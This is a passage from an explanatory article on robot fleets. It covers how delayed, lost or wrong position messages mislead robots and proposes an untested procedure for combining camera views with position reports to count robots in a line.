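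The evidence comes from one simulated scene and a choice between two corridors. In all 102 live tests on a real robot's camera, the summary correctly indicated whether the hazard was present, but the robot did not use the result to drive. A simple rule that measured how much red was in the picture also scored 100 per cent on those images.

### When messages are late, lost or wrong

A late report gives a position the robot has already left. If the robot moves at speed v and the report is t seconds old, the error is up to vt. To keep it below half the spacing between robots, the delay must satisfy

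t < d / (2v)

For robots 0.5 m apart moving at 0.5 m/s, the limit on a position report's age is half a second. A report one second old could place the fourth robot where the fifth is now. Wang and colleagues kept the delay fixed, so their results don't show how quickly performance would decline with older reports.

A lost report can make a robot seem absent. If five robots each send one message, and each message independently has a 10 per cent chance of getting lost, all five arrive only 59 per cent of the time. If every robot sends its message three times, the chance that at least one copy from each arrives rises to 99.5 per cent. Repetition doesn't help when a wall blocks the radio or a robot has no power, so a missing report shouldn't count as proof that a robot is gone.

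A wrong report can be worse, because it may look normal. Wang and colleagues replaced the scout's message with a real one from a different simulated arena, and the navigator's success rate fell from 100 per cent to 49.2 per cent. Blank messages and random noise had much the same effect. The navigator had learned to rely on the message and could not check it.

Position reports can go wrong in similar ways if a robot's wheels slip, its map has a different origin from the others' or its clock is wrong. A planner may also infer too much from an accurate report. Shefi and colleagues point out that a monitoring system based on regular radio signals may not detect that a robot is stuck if it is still transmitting. The reported position would be right, but it would not show that "the third robot is moving forward".

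### A procedure for the robot line

The methods above suggest a way to handle the robot line. This is a synthesis, and nobody appears to have tested the steps together.

1. Count what is visible. A detector and a depth sensor list each visible robot with its position on the floor. The VLM may describe these robots but may not add any.
2. Mark the hidden region. The system traces each line of sight to the first surface it meets and marks every place beyond where a whole robot could stand unseen.
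3. Compare the view with the position reports. The system discards reports that are too old and matches the rest to visible robots or to places in the hidden region.
4. Move the camera if the view and the reports disagree. They disagree if a report places a robot where the camera should see at least part of it but does not, or if the camera sees a robot that no report explains.
5. Otherwise, report a range, and state which robots the camera saw and which it knows of only from messages.

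Let s be the number of robots the camera sees, h the number of other robots that report positions in the hidden region, and u the number of robots in the fleet still unaccounted for. If no robots from outside the fleet are present, the line contains between s and s + h + u robots.

From 0.3 m, the camera sees one robot, and four others report positions behind it. The view and the reports are compatible. The range is one to five, and five is correct if all the reports are. If one report is lost, h falls from four to three and u rises from zero to one, so the range stays the same. A system that only counted messages would have reported four.

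Now suppose the camera is at 1 m and the third robot has driven away, but its last report still places it in the line. The second robot hides the floor at that spot, but almost half of the third robot would be visible above the second if it were still there. The depth sensor measures about 3.5 m in that visible area, the distance to the fourth robot, so the report conflicts with the view. The system should first request a new report, which takes less effort than moving, and then look from the side if the conflict remains.

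Even when the view and the reports are compatible, the range may be too wide for the task. A planner that has to assign exactly five jobs would then still have a reason to move the camera, ideally to a height or angle where every reported position is visible. If the robot can't reach such a viewpoint, the planner can start with the one robot the camera has confirmed and assign each further job only after another robot has accepted it.
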